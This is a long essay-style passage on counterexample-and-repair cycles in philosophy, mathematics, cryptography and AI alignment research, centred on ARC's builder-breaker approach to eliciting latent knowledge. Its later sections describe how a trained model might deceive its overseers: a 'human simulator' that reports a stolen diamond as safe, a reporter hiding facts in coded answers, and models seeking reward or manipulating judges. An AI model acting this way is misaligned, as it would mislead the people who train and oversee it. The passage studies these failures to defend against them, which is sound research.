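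The mathematicians also had an easier task in one respect. Cauchy's theorem, as Lakatos amends it, states only what follows if a solid meets the two conditions, so it is not refuted by the jointless frame, which meets neither and still has a total of 2. A definition of knowledge has to include every case of knowledge and exclude everything else. An epistemologist could consider only easy cases, for example people who look at ordinary objects in good light with no fakes nearby. Those people probably all know what they are looking at, but a description of them would not define knowledge, since people also know things about history, arithmetic and the future.

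The pupil Pi doubts that the formula was ever wrong. Pi thinks the people who first stated it had in mind solids without hollows, tunnels or ring-shaped faces, and it was true of those. The critics then stretched the word "polyhedron" to cover things nobody had meant. The teacher has already pointed out that a counterexample can be an objective criticism only if people agree on what the words mean.

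But mathematicians did not have to settle which solids Euler's generation had meant. They could state precisely which solids they were talking about and prove what was true of them. If an epistemologist answers a counterexample by stipulating which beliefs count as "knowledge," critics can reply that the question was about what people already call knowledge.

### What counts as keeping a secret?

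The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano looks for training methods that work even in the worst case. He tests each one by trying to tell a plausible story in which it fails. In *My research methodology* he points to the early days of modern cryptography as a case where similar work led to exact definitions. As he describes it, cryptographers began by telling stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and only gradually arrived at definitions such as "semantic security".

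Such a definition has to exclude cases like the following. In some systems, anyone can encrypt a message for a general using a key the general has published, but only the general can decrypt it. Suppose encrypting the same message always gives the same result. A spy intercepts a message to the general and suspects that it says either "attack" or "retreat". He encrypts both words with the published key, sees which result matches the intercepted message, and so learns the secret without breaking the code.

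One repair is to mix something random into every message, so that the same word comes out differently each time. But someone might then think of a case where the spy learns only whether the message contains a number or mentions a certain town. Designers could keep blocking such leaks one at a time without ever knowing whether they had found them all.

In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a definition that covers every leak of this sort. Roughly, an encryption method is semantically secure if whatever a spy could feasibly work out about a message from its encrypted form, he could have worked out almost as well without it, given the message's length. Cryptographers often use an equivalent test, a game in which the spy chooses two messages of the same length. Someone tosses a coin to pick one, encrypts it and gives him the result, and he has to say which message it was. The method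 is secure if no feasible strategy does noticeably better than guessing, which is right half the time. The general's original system fails this test because the spy can encrypt both messages himself, compare them with the result he was given, and be right every time.

With this definition, a counterexample is a strategy that wins the game noticeably more than half the time. Cryptographers can prove that a strategy does this, so nobody has to judge whether a story about a spy is a real case of a leaked secret. Goldwasser and Micali also described a method and proved that anyone with such a strategy against it could solve a problem about large numbers that mathematicians believe to be hard. The method's users still depend on that belief, but they don't have to check the method against each new kind of leak that someone thinks of.

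Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secrecy rejects systems that many users would have called safe, such as one that leaks a single unimportant fact. Cryptographers accepted this departure from the ordinary meaning of "secret" because the definition gave them something they could prove.

The game leaves out the advantage of a spy who can also trick the general into decrypting other messages, so cryptographers wrote stronger definitions to cover such spies. Christiano notes that cryptographers still sometimes go back to informal stories when they need a new definition. His second example is the "zero-knowledge proof", which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Researchers worked with everyday ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them exactly.

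Christiano gives these examples in a few lines, as a comparison, not a history of cryptography. He also grants that most theoretical computer scientists spend little time on vague definitions before reaching exact ones. The examples show that stories about failure can lead to an exact definition, but not how often they do.

### Language models play the game

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) ran the cycle as an experiment, with language models in place of philosophers. They chose ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "game", "sandwich", "to lie" and "to know". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a short first definition of each, such as "an activity done for fun" for "game". One copy of a model then described a case that the definition got wrong, another copy revised the definition, and so on. Drucker and Mahowald told the revising model not to switch to a different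 concept, make the definition trivial or just list exceptions.

In the longer version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random. Each concept had six chains of 50 rounds, for a total of 6,000 rounds of counterexample and repair. The models saw all the earlier rounds in half the chains and only the latest definition in the other half. In the shorter version, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the counterexamples and the repairs for ten rounds. Opus 4.5 also judged both versions, deciding whether each counterexample it checked was valid and scoring a sample of the definitions for accuracy and conciseness.

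In the 50-round chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy score rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed flat, while its conciseness score fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. The share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% at the start to 9% in the last round. Seeing the earlier rounds made no clear difference.

Drucker and Mahowald think the rate of valid counterexamples more likely fell because the models ran out of good objections than because the definitions had become too good to refute. If the definitions had become that good, their accuracy should have kept rising, and it did not. Drucker and Mahowald also think many later repairs dealt with problems that did not exist. This was hard to avoid because the design required a repair after every counterexample, valid or not. On average, the judge accepted 21% of the counterexamples in these chains. At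 that rate, about 40 of the 50 repairs in a chain answered an objection that the judge would have rejected.

Philosophers do not revise a definition every time somebody objects to it. Most kept belief as a condition on knowledge, for example, despite Radford's story about Albert and the quiz.

To check Opus's judgments, Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy then rated 60 counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus chains. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. Individual raters disagreed with Opus 108 times, and in 96 of those cases the rater rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. The figures from the longer chains are therefore probably too high.

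Some of the cases were easy. Everyone agreed that a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it is still playing a game, so a game need not be fun for the person playing it. Everyone also agreed that a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away is not a counterexample to the idea that neighbours live close by, since two miles can be close in the countryside.

Other cases were harder. Opus counted children's make-believe without rules as a game, but four of the five people did not. The five also disagreed about whether a mother who says "You left the milk out again" is accusing her child of doing something wrong. Three accepted this case as a counterexample to a definition of accusing, and two did not. Each pair of people agreed on between 57% and 78% of the cases, and some of that agreement would have happened by chance.

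The results also varied by concept. In the Opus chains, 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour" were valid, compared with 12% for "mistake". About four times in each chain for "expert", the models added and then dropped the requirement that an expert understand principles. Epistemologists have done something similar, tightening a condition to exclude Henry and loosening it to include Jenny. Drucker and Mahowald suggest that models may define "to know" fairly well simply because philosophers have written so much about it. That would make it a poor test of whether a model can improve a definition by itself.

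### What might newer models change?

All four models are at least a year old, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, which would probably find better counterexamples. The first objection in each chain was valid 69% of the time when Opus 4.5 wrote it, compared with 48% when the three older or smaller models took turns. But by the sixth to tenth rounds, only 17% to 30% of Opus's counterexamples were valid.

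A stronger model might also reply that an alleged counterexample is not one, which the procedure did not allow. If it could do this reliably, the definitions should at least stop growing unnecessarily. Researchers could also measure progress better by scoring each definition on a fixed set of cases that the models had never seen, instead of asking a judge for an overall mark. And they could ask why a definition failed before asking for a new one, which is closer to what Lakatos's teacher does with Cauchy's proof.

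More capable models would not remove the disagreements about make-believe and the milk, because people who fully understood those cases gave different answers. If a model defined "game" to suit four of the five people, the fifth would still consider the definition wrong and could keep producing counterexamples.

Drucker and Mahowald did not ask people to play the same game for 50 rounds, so their experiment does not show whether human philosophers would have done better in that time. They point out that philosophers have improved their definitions over long periods, for example in work on causation. The experiment does show, however, that repeating the steps is not enough to produce progress.

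### What helps a cycle to end

A few cycles are too few to establish a law, but comparing them suggests that an agreed test of what counts as a counterexample helps bring a cycle to an end. Cryptographers have such a test in the game with two messages. Mathematicians agreed on how many corners a picture frame has, but for decades they disagreed on whether it was a polyhedron, and during that time the same exceptions kept coming back. Epistemologists mostly agree about Smith's case, but they and the public are divided about Henry's.

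Philosophers largely agreed about Mrs Grabit and the sheep behind the hill but still found no exact definition that fitted both cases, so agreement alone is not enough to end the cycle. Repairs also need guidance beyond the latest counterexample. Cauchy's proof guided repairs to the formula about polyhedra, because each exception broke a particular step. Epistemologists have had no such proof. The nearest thing is Zagzebski's recipe, which explains why many definitions fail but does not supply one that works.

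A proof that no solution exists can also end a cycle. Wantzel proved that no method using only ruler and compass can trisect every angle. No one has proved that knowledge cannot be defined, and Williamson's reasons for pessimism fall well short of a proof.

The cycle is also more likely to end if people are free to change what they are trying to define. Mathematicians could replace "all polyhedra" with "all simple polyhedra whose faces divide in the right way", and cryptographers could choose a stricter notion of secrecy than the everyday one. This freedom matters less when the goal is exact from the start, as with Fermat's last theorem, which Wiles proved as originally stated. It matters a great deal with an everyday word such as "game", which people apply differently in unusual cases. No exact definition can match everyone's usage, so somebody has to decide some of the cases.

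Epistemologists have a little of this freedom to choose a definition. People disagree about whether Henry knows he is looking at a barn, so a philosopher could decide that he does, and choose a definition for its simplicity or its usefulness in picking out good informants. It would be harder to decide that Smith knows that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, because nearly everyone would say the philosopher was no longer talking about knowledge.

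## What is the builder-breaker method, and how is it meant to finish?

The worst-case search that Christiano compared to early cryptography is also a cycle of counterexample and repair. In 2021 he described how it should work and end, and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley that tries to make future AI systems act in line with human interests. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a two-week visit, ARC has a reputation for being unusually theoretical.

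Christiano's main fear is an AI that strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ideas for preventing this depend on what neural networks tend to learn, which might change as the networks grow. A method could work on AI systems about as capable as people but fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. He therefore wants a training method that works whatever the networks learn. It must also use only a little more computing power than ordinary training, because developers would be tempted to skip a method that used much more.

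### Stories of failure

*My research methodology* describes two alternating jobs. Christiano thinks of a training algorithm that might be safe, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a deceptive AI or costs too much. One such story rules the algorithm out, and he then repairs it or looks for a new one. A story counts as plausible, even if it is unlikely, as long as it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the world.

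Sometimes the story itself fails. One proposal, "imitative generalization", has developers search for a description of the world that people can understand and use to predict the training data. Christiano imagined an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms. To predict as well as the AI, people would need a description with all the atoms in it. Adding how the atoms make up people and cameras would lengthen the description without improving its predictions, so the search would leave that out.

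This story is impossible because the AI's own computer is part of the world, and a computer cannot simulate itself atom by atom. Christiano then supposed that the AI reasons roughly about some things but still uses concepts unfamiliar to people, and the difficulty returned.

He described two ways for the work to succeed. In the first, somebody finds a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story, and developers then build and test it. He didn't expect a proof that it was safe, only convincing arguments and some years of trying and failing to break it. In the second, every algorithm fails, but the failure stories together give a general account of why the problem might have no solution. That account might also identify an extra assumption about the world that would make a solution possible.

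In 2021 Christiano guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm that nobody could break in this way. His optimism came partly from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out clearly why they can't. He thought one big reason for doubt was that his problem was much less precise than the problems in those fields. Nobody had said exactly what makes a story plausible, or which facts about the world an algorithm may rely on.

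### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applied this method to the problem of how to train an AI to report truthfully what it knows, including things its trainers cannot check. The problem is now called ELK, after the report's title.

In their example, an AI runs a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. People judge which predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for plans that lead to footage they like. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage would look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

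To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering. Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, and the screen later rips. The predictor could hardly foresee the rip without representing the screen in some way, so it seems natural to say it knows about the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore proposed adding a second part to the AI, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

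They treat the search for a way to train the reporter as a game between two roles, a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible situation in which it might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the training should produce in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the same training could produce instead.
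5. The builder can argue that the breaker's situation is impossible, or that the training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker needs a new situation. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy.

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where people can tell from the footage what happened, hoping it will also answer truthfully in hard ones. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net, a network of facts with arrows showing which depend on which. They use it to work out how likely each fact is from what they have observed. The two networks may divide up the world differently. People might have one entry for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag", while the predictor has a separate entry for what is at each point in space.

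The builder wants a reporter that converts the predictor's entries into people's entries and uses them to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues call this the direct translator. But training could also produce a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the predicted footage alone, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal.

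| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the third case, which the training leaves out because people could not label it correctly. So nothing in the training favours the direct translator. If people mislabelled some of the easy cases, the training would favour the human simulator, because it would reproduce their mistakes.

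Real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets. But the breaker's situation is possible, and the builder is looking for a strategy that works in every possible situation.

### Better answers to learn from

The builder next looks for somebody who knows what happened even when the footage is misleading. A trusted operator runs the vault's machinery, tries to fool onlookers, and then answers the questions truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an onlooker thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulated the onlooker would now give wrong answers in training.

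The breaker replies with a more thorough simulator, which checks for all hundred flaws before answering. A human operator can use only tricks that people can understand, so this simulator does as well in training as the direct translator. But the vault's AI might later use a trick that depends on physics nobody understands, such as a way of corrupting the camera's memory through its transistors. The simulator would then answer that the diamond was safe.

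To close this gap, the builder tries to extend what people understand. AI assistants could run experiments and explain the results, so that the operator could invent and label subtler tricks. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and competent.

The breaker objects that gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, does not require anyone to understand the result. It adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors. A network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computation to train than one that could also explain why they fold that way. If the same is true of the vault, assistants with a practical budget could not teach people everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulated the best-informed people would then miss any tampering they could recognize only with the knowledge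 they lacked.

At this point the builder can try imitative generalization, which has people adopt whatever description of the world predicts best within the budget. But that description may contain no entry for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people couldn't use it to say whether a robber took the diamond.

### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Christiano and colleagues concluded that better training data would not be enough. They turned to the reporter's inner workings and considered five penalties that might make training favour the direct translator.

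One proposal is to penalize complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct translator only has to specify how people's concepts match the predictor's. But if the predictor is big enough and its concepts strange enough, the matching could be more complicated than a model of a person.

The builder also penalises reporters that wait for the predictor's later results. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, but the human simulator has to wait for the rest of the footage, in case it reveals the theft.

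The breaker then imagines a careful thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only afterwards decides whether to steal it. Once the camera is rigged, people are going to believe the diamond is there, even though the thief hasn't yet decided whether to take it. A bad reporter could answer "Yes" right away, while a truthful one would have to wait.

The breaker was less sure of winning against the last penalty, which is for answers that are inconsistent across many situations. If two plans were nearly identical, but the tampering was obvious in one and hidden in the other, people would be suspicious of a reporter that mentioned tampering only in the first. A bad reporter would have to make all its answers look consistent, which might take more computation than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in some possible situations there would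 be a way to do this with little computation, but they called their argument far from watertight.

### Which failures count

The breaker must argue that the AI understood the question, that its answer was clearly wrong, and that it knew the answer was wrong. The best evidence that it knew is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

This test needs questions with a clearly right answer, such as whether a diamond is in a room, and many questions don't have one. If an AI assembles an object atom by atom to look like a strawberry, it is unclear whether the object is a strawberry, so neither answer counts as a failure. Similarly, if people think bad air causes flu and the AI makes its predictions using viruses, Christiano and colleagues would not accept a case about whether there was bad air at a party, because the people's idea of bad air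 is too confused to make one answer clearly right.

They also put off defining what it means for an AI to know something. They listed some signs of knowledge, such as something in the AI's computation that reliably correlates with the fact in question, where this correlation helps the AI do its task. They did not claim that these signs were necessary or sufficient for knowledge. For the time being, they relied on people to judge each case. Every strategy so far had failed in cases they thought were easy to judge, and they expected to have made a lot of progress by the time the judgements became hard.

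Christiano and colleagues thought this narrow version of ELK might be enough for safety. If an AI reliably keeps people alive and free to think, they can work out harder questions later. If it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

Christiano put the chance that the worst-case version of ELK could be solved at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In its report, ARC was optimistic that it would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

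### The prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy. An entry only had to survive the counterexamples ARC had already described, so that the breaker would need a new one, and did not have to solve ELK. ARC listed nine features of a hard case, including a predictor much larger than anything people could understand and tampering that no later action would reveal.

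The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000, but nobody won the top prize. Some entries contained ideas that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC grouped about 90% of the proposals into families and described how the breaker would respond to each family.

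The largest group of winners tried to make truthful answers useful to a second AI. In *ELK contest submission* (Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, 2022), the second AI must predict what happens next using only the reporter's answers. The human simulator's answers leave out whatever people would miss, so predictions based on them should be worse.

The breaker's first reply was that a reporter could hide information in the wording of its answers. Several entrants blocked this, for example by allowing only a few possible answers to each question. But the reporter could still hide information in its answers to questions that people cannot check. Its answers about the dark side of the moon, for example, could be a code for facts about the vault. Entrants could rule out questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage leaves open many other facts that the reporter could use as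 its code.

Sam Marks proposed penalising sudden changes in the reporter's answers. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in each of ten thefts, taking half as long each time. In the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it. The direct translator says that the diamond is gone in all ten cases. The human simulator says so in the first nine and then switches, although the tenth theft is almost the same as the ninth.

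To use this idea, the builder has to measure how much the world has changed. The obvious measure, how much the predictor's internal state has changed, may not work because the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence would change the state only slightly but could correspond to a large change in the world. The direct translator's answers would then change a lot too.

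ARC was more confident in some of its counterexamples than in others. Some of the winners proposed compressing the predictor's state, so that the reporter would have enough information to answer questions but not enough to work out what people would believe. ARC described how a bad reporter could survive this, but did not know whether any computer could carry out the method with a reasonable amount of computation.

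### From asking the AI to explaining it

The contest produced neither of the endings Christiano had described. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) kept looking for a method that would work in the worst case, but it shifted its focus from training AIs to answer questions toward finding formal explanations of what neural networks do. On its website, ARC calls this the most promising approach to the agenda it set out in the ELK report.

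The two projects are connected. If developers could explain why an AI's answers are right in training, they could use that explanation to predict when the answers will stop being right. They could then detect, without relying on the AI's answers, whether it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the project the more exact goal of predicting a network's behaviour better than testing it on random inputs would. Suppose an AI causes a catastrophe only when three independent events happen together, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 10<sup>18</sup>, and estimating it by random testing would take about 10<sup>18</sup> tests. Somebody who understood how the three events combine could estimate each chance separately, with about three million tests in all, and multiply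 the results.

ARC expects computer programs, rather than people, to read the explanations of real networks, which might be as long and as hard to understand as the networks themselves. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network, that a program can use to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing could in the same time.

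ARC itself pointed out a counterexample to the first version of this principle. The "explanation" could consist of the right answer, and the program could copy it out. ARC repaired this by asking for the average in a context chosen at random from a very large set, so that a short explanation couldn't list all the answers.

The principle also requires the program to be "mechanistic", meaning it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, a mechanistic program may not assume that it will output 1 on the others, unless the explanation supplies a reason. ARC had no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it thought its judgements about which programs qualify were firm enough to guide its research.

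By 2025 ARC had programs that matched random testing on some simple problems. In one problem, many flat surfaces cut through a space at random, and the program estimates how much of the space lies on the chosen side of every surface. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton discusses work on simple untrained networks, whose parameters are still random.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup plan (Christiano, 2026). The plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation of a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is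 less than 50% likely.

He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals at about 10%. This estimate is not directly comparable with his 25–50% from 2021, because the new one requires ARC to succeed before AI makes its human researchers unnecessary. He told a reader that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. ARC's test collection includes a network with 432 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest AI models have trillions.

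Christiano calls the new project a specific and falsifiable bet. In the ELK game, the builder could win only when the breaker ran out of counterexamples, and nobody could say how long to wait before concluding that this had happened. The new project has a definite test, which is whether a program can estimate a network's behaviour as well as random testing does in the same time. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding that out within six to twelve months.

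## Does the builder-breaker method risk the same endless cycle?

Less than a year after the ELK report came out, another alignment researcher, Demski (2022), wrote in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that its builder-breaker game is to an extent just "the ordinary philosophical method". A footnote adds that he means analytic philosophy especially, the tradition in which Gettier and his critics worked. "Deconfusion" is a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, which defines it as, roughly, the ability to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense (quoted in LessWrong's *Deconfusion*).

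Demski meant the comparison as a recommendation. He sees the game as cooperative, since both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe. The builder tries not to miss a plan that would work, and the breaker tries not to accept one that would fail. Demski also expects the plans and objections to start out informal and become precise. He takes it as a good sign when the breaker can find only fiddly technical faults, because a breaker who thought the plan hopeless should have produced a counterexample to the whole plan.

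The search for a definition of knowledge gives a reason to doubt that small objections mean a proposal is nearly right. Lehrer and Paxson's fourth clause dealt with a fiddly objection, but nobody had yet explained what "completely justified" meant. Objections may instead be small because critics are focusing on the proposal's newest clause.

### How plausible is plausible?

In a comment on *My research methodology*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked Christiano what made a story of failure "plausible". Under a loose standard, Christiano would reject any method that could fail in some logically and physically possible way, while under a strict one he would only be asking whether failure was the most likely outcome. Christiano told another commenter, Rohin Shah, that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows it isn't.

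"Plausible" is about as vague here as "near" is in the safety condition on knowledge. The vagueness of "near" makes the safety condition hard to refute, but the vagueness of "plausible" makes a training method hard to accept, because Christiano gives the breaker the benefit of the doubt. Researchers who followed his rule could go on rejecting methods for decades with no way of telling that they had been too strict.

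Demski suggests using probabilities. A builder can argue that a plan will probably work, and the breaker's story then matters only if it is likely enough. Suppose a plan fails only if ten coins all land tails. The chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if failure would be catastrophic. With a billion coins, the chance is too small to worry about. But nobody can calculate the chance that training produces a human simulator as they can with coin flips, so builder and breaker may still disagree about how likely a story is.

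### A recipe for dishonest models

Demski generalises from the human simulator. If people teach an AI by giving feedback on what it does, the feedback will fit the behaviour they had in mind. It will also fit a model that has worked out how the feedback is produced and aims only for good marks. One version of this problem is "wireheading", in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal. Demski does not predict that AI systems trained with rewards will do this, but he argues that the rewards cannot rule it out, because a system that would wirehead can earn them too.

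Repaired proposals tend to face the same objection as the originals. Everitt and colleagues proposed letting people judge imagined situations as well as the AI's current one, so that they could give a low mark to a situation in which the AI tampers with its rewards. Demski replies that the AI might then manipulate whoever judges the imagined situations. The Alignment Research Center describes a similar exchange from its prize contest. A human simulator says the diamond is safe whenever the footage looks good, so one idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world that fits the footage, and then describe that world, so its answers would vary without being any more truthful.

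The table compares Demski's argument step by step with Zagzebski's recipe for counterexamples, although Demski does not mention Zagzebski and she was not writing about AI. In the table, X is whatever a definition adds to true belief.

| | Defining knowledge | Training an honest model |
|---|---|---|
| Claim under attack | A true belief that has X is knowledge | A model that answers truthfully throughout training and earns good marks is honest |
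| Premise 1 | X does not guarantee truth, so a false belief can have X | Good marks do not guarantee truth, so a false answer can earn one when people cannot check it |
| Premise 2 | Luck could make that belief true and leave X unchanged | People can check the answers used in training, so a model that aims only at good marks will give true answers there |
| Premise 3 | A belief that is true by luck is not knowledge | A model that gives true answers only where people can check them is not honest |
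| Conclusion | Some true belief has X but is not knowledge | Some model answers truthfully throughout training and earns good marks but is not honest |

In both columns the answers are right for the wrong reason. Smith is right about Barcelona because Brown happens to be there, and the human simulator is right about the vault because people happen to have a good view of it. Premise 3 is easier to defend for the model than for Smith. A philosopher can accept every fact of the story and still say that Smith knows, but the human simulator will eventually give the false answer that a stolen diamond is safe.

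### Where the parallel breaks down

One possible counterexample refutes a definition of knowledge, because a definition has to be right in every possible case, but a training method only has to produce one good model. Even if a dishonest model would score the same as an honest one, training might not produce it. Zagzebski's recipe has no step that corresponds to this question of what training would produce. A builder can therefore accept the whole right-hand column and still argue that training tends to find the honest model.

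Demski agrees that this could work, but training would need what he calls a good prior, a built-in preference for models that do not deceive over similar models that do. If researchers had a measure of simplicity that reliably filtered out models of the training process, he would consider the problem of deceptive models basically solved. But he doubts the obvious measures would do this, because the shortest program that fits a great deal of data about our universe might well contain a model of the universe, presumably including the AI's own training.

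A builder can also make the marks depend on how a model reaches its answers. Demski thinks training will have to use networks' internals in this way, and that this could in principle remove the ambiguity completely. This would be like choosing an X that no false belief can have, such as being caused by the fact believed. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts something close to the right-hand column for training based only on behaviour. He sees no way for such training to penalise a model for merely seeking reward, since the model can respond by trying harder to avoid penalties.

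Looking inside a model may not be enough either. Christiano illustrates this with a test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, choose a whole number *a* and check whether *a*<sup>*n*</sup> − *a* is a multiple of *n*. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails for most choices of *a*. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes whatever *a* is. Someone who watched a computer run this test on 561 and on a prime would see the same kind of calculation with the same result. Similarly, a model might approve some plans because they keep the diamond safe and others because they fool the cameras, and its internal workings might look the same in both cases. Mathematicians do have better tests for primes, so the example shows what such a case would look like but doesn't show that AI systems will be like this.

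In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives a more general reason for concern. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis would reveal anything except which inputs give which outputs. If a network's parameters could be scrambled like this, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch networks while they train and record each new structure as it forms.

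Anyone who uses a model's internals also has to say which internal workings are good. ARC wants to detect whether an output looks good "for the right reasons", a project it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. Winer writes that the idea sounds sensible in English but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Sosa and Zagzebski had much the same problem when they required a belief to be true *because of* the believer's skill or virtue but could not fully explain "because".

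### Do counterexamples push researchers into a corner?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected to Demski's post in a comment. He thought the game encourages researchers to assume one speculative danger after another, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have lost touch with the real problem.

Turner's example was a network that learns first by imitating people and then from rewards for approaching a diamond. A breaker can object that the network might learn to care about the reward instead of the diamond. Turner conjectured that a network fresh from imitation would have a concept of a diamond but no detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would then strengthen its interest in diamonds, and later training would have little reason to build an interest in reward. He admitted that this might be wrong. He complained that researchers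 hear the breaker's story and conclude that basic reinforcement learning cannot work, when they could ask under what conditions the story comes true. For example, they could find the concepts that guide an imitation-trained network's decisions and watch which ones the rewards strengthen.

Demski replied that the builder is free to answer a counterexample with this kind of argument, or to run the experiment. He described the game as a search in which players estimate how promising each region is and return to a neglected region when the others disappoint. Treating every counterexample as final is a mistake in how they play. But he admitted to a bias against experiments, because he did not see how experiments on today's systems could support confident conclusions about highly capable ones. He also suspected that a big enough network would by chance already contain both parts that model its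 training and parts that respond to diamonds, so the rewards would have to favour one over the other.

Turner accepted that he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version, and that most of his point had been about experiments. He did not accept the argument about large networks, because he expected the first updates to build on simple features that come up constantly, as edge detectors do in image recognition, well before the network had any model of its training. He added that the argument would count against every possible training signal, even a perfect one.

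Turner meant that last remark as an objection, but it can also be read as a description of the recipe. If an argument defeats every signal of one kind, that is a reason to try a different kind, and Demski had already named two, a good prior and training that looks inside the network. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how networks learn, unlike the dispute over whether Henry knows he is looking at a barn.

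Some evidence supports Turner's complaint about practice. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) has readers write a proposal and then attack it until they feel "a lot more pessimistic" about it than when they started. Someone who attacked a sound proposal and found nothing wrong would never finish. The exercise also quotes Schneier's law, a warning from computer security that anyone can design a system they themselves can't break. Failing to find a counterexample therefore means little until other people have tried. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025) recommends playing the game five or ten times as much as one otherwise would, so the habits people learn from it matter.

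### One good method is enough

A builder needs only one method that works. If a method reliably produces honest models, it doesn't matter that there are other honest models it would never produce. Objections like Radford's, about a quiz contestant who knows a date without believing it, therefore have no equivalent for builders. Builders should also be able to avoid the epistemologists' cycle of tightening a condition to exclude Henry and then loosening it to include Jenny.

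The requirement that a method not need many more resources than ordinary training brings back part of the trap, because a method can now be too strict as well as too lenient. In one of Christiano's stories, a predictor has learned to work out what is happening off camera, such as what code a computer is running, and its human overseers cannot check this even with the help of AI assistants. Developers who refuse to rely on such predictions fall behind competitors who do, but if they rely on them, the AI may choose a plan in which the unseen computers fool the cameras.

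But cost is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. Christiano says it matters a great deal whether a safe method costs 1.01 times as much as ordinary training or 101 times. A method that costs a little more than its rivals may still be good enough, whereas a definition that excludes Jenny is wrong. Methods that Christiano's rule excludes would also become usable if companies agreed to pay more or governments required them to.

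Because only one method has to work, the search can also succeed despite many failures. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance, there would be about a 78% chance that at least one worked. But Christiano does not think the approaches are independent. In *Returning to ARC*, he expects methods of shaping what networks learn to succeed or fail largely together, and he thinks the same about methods of monitoring and controlling them.

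### Asking for something else

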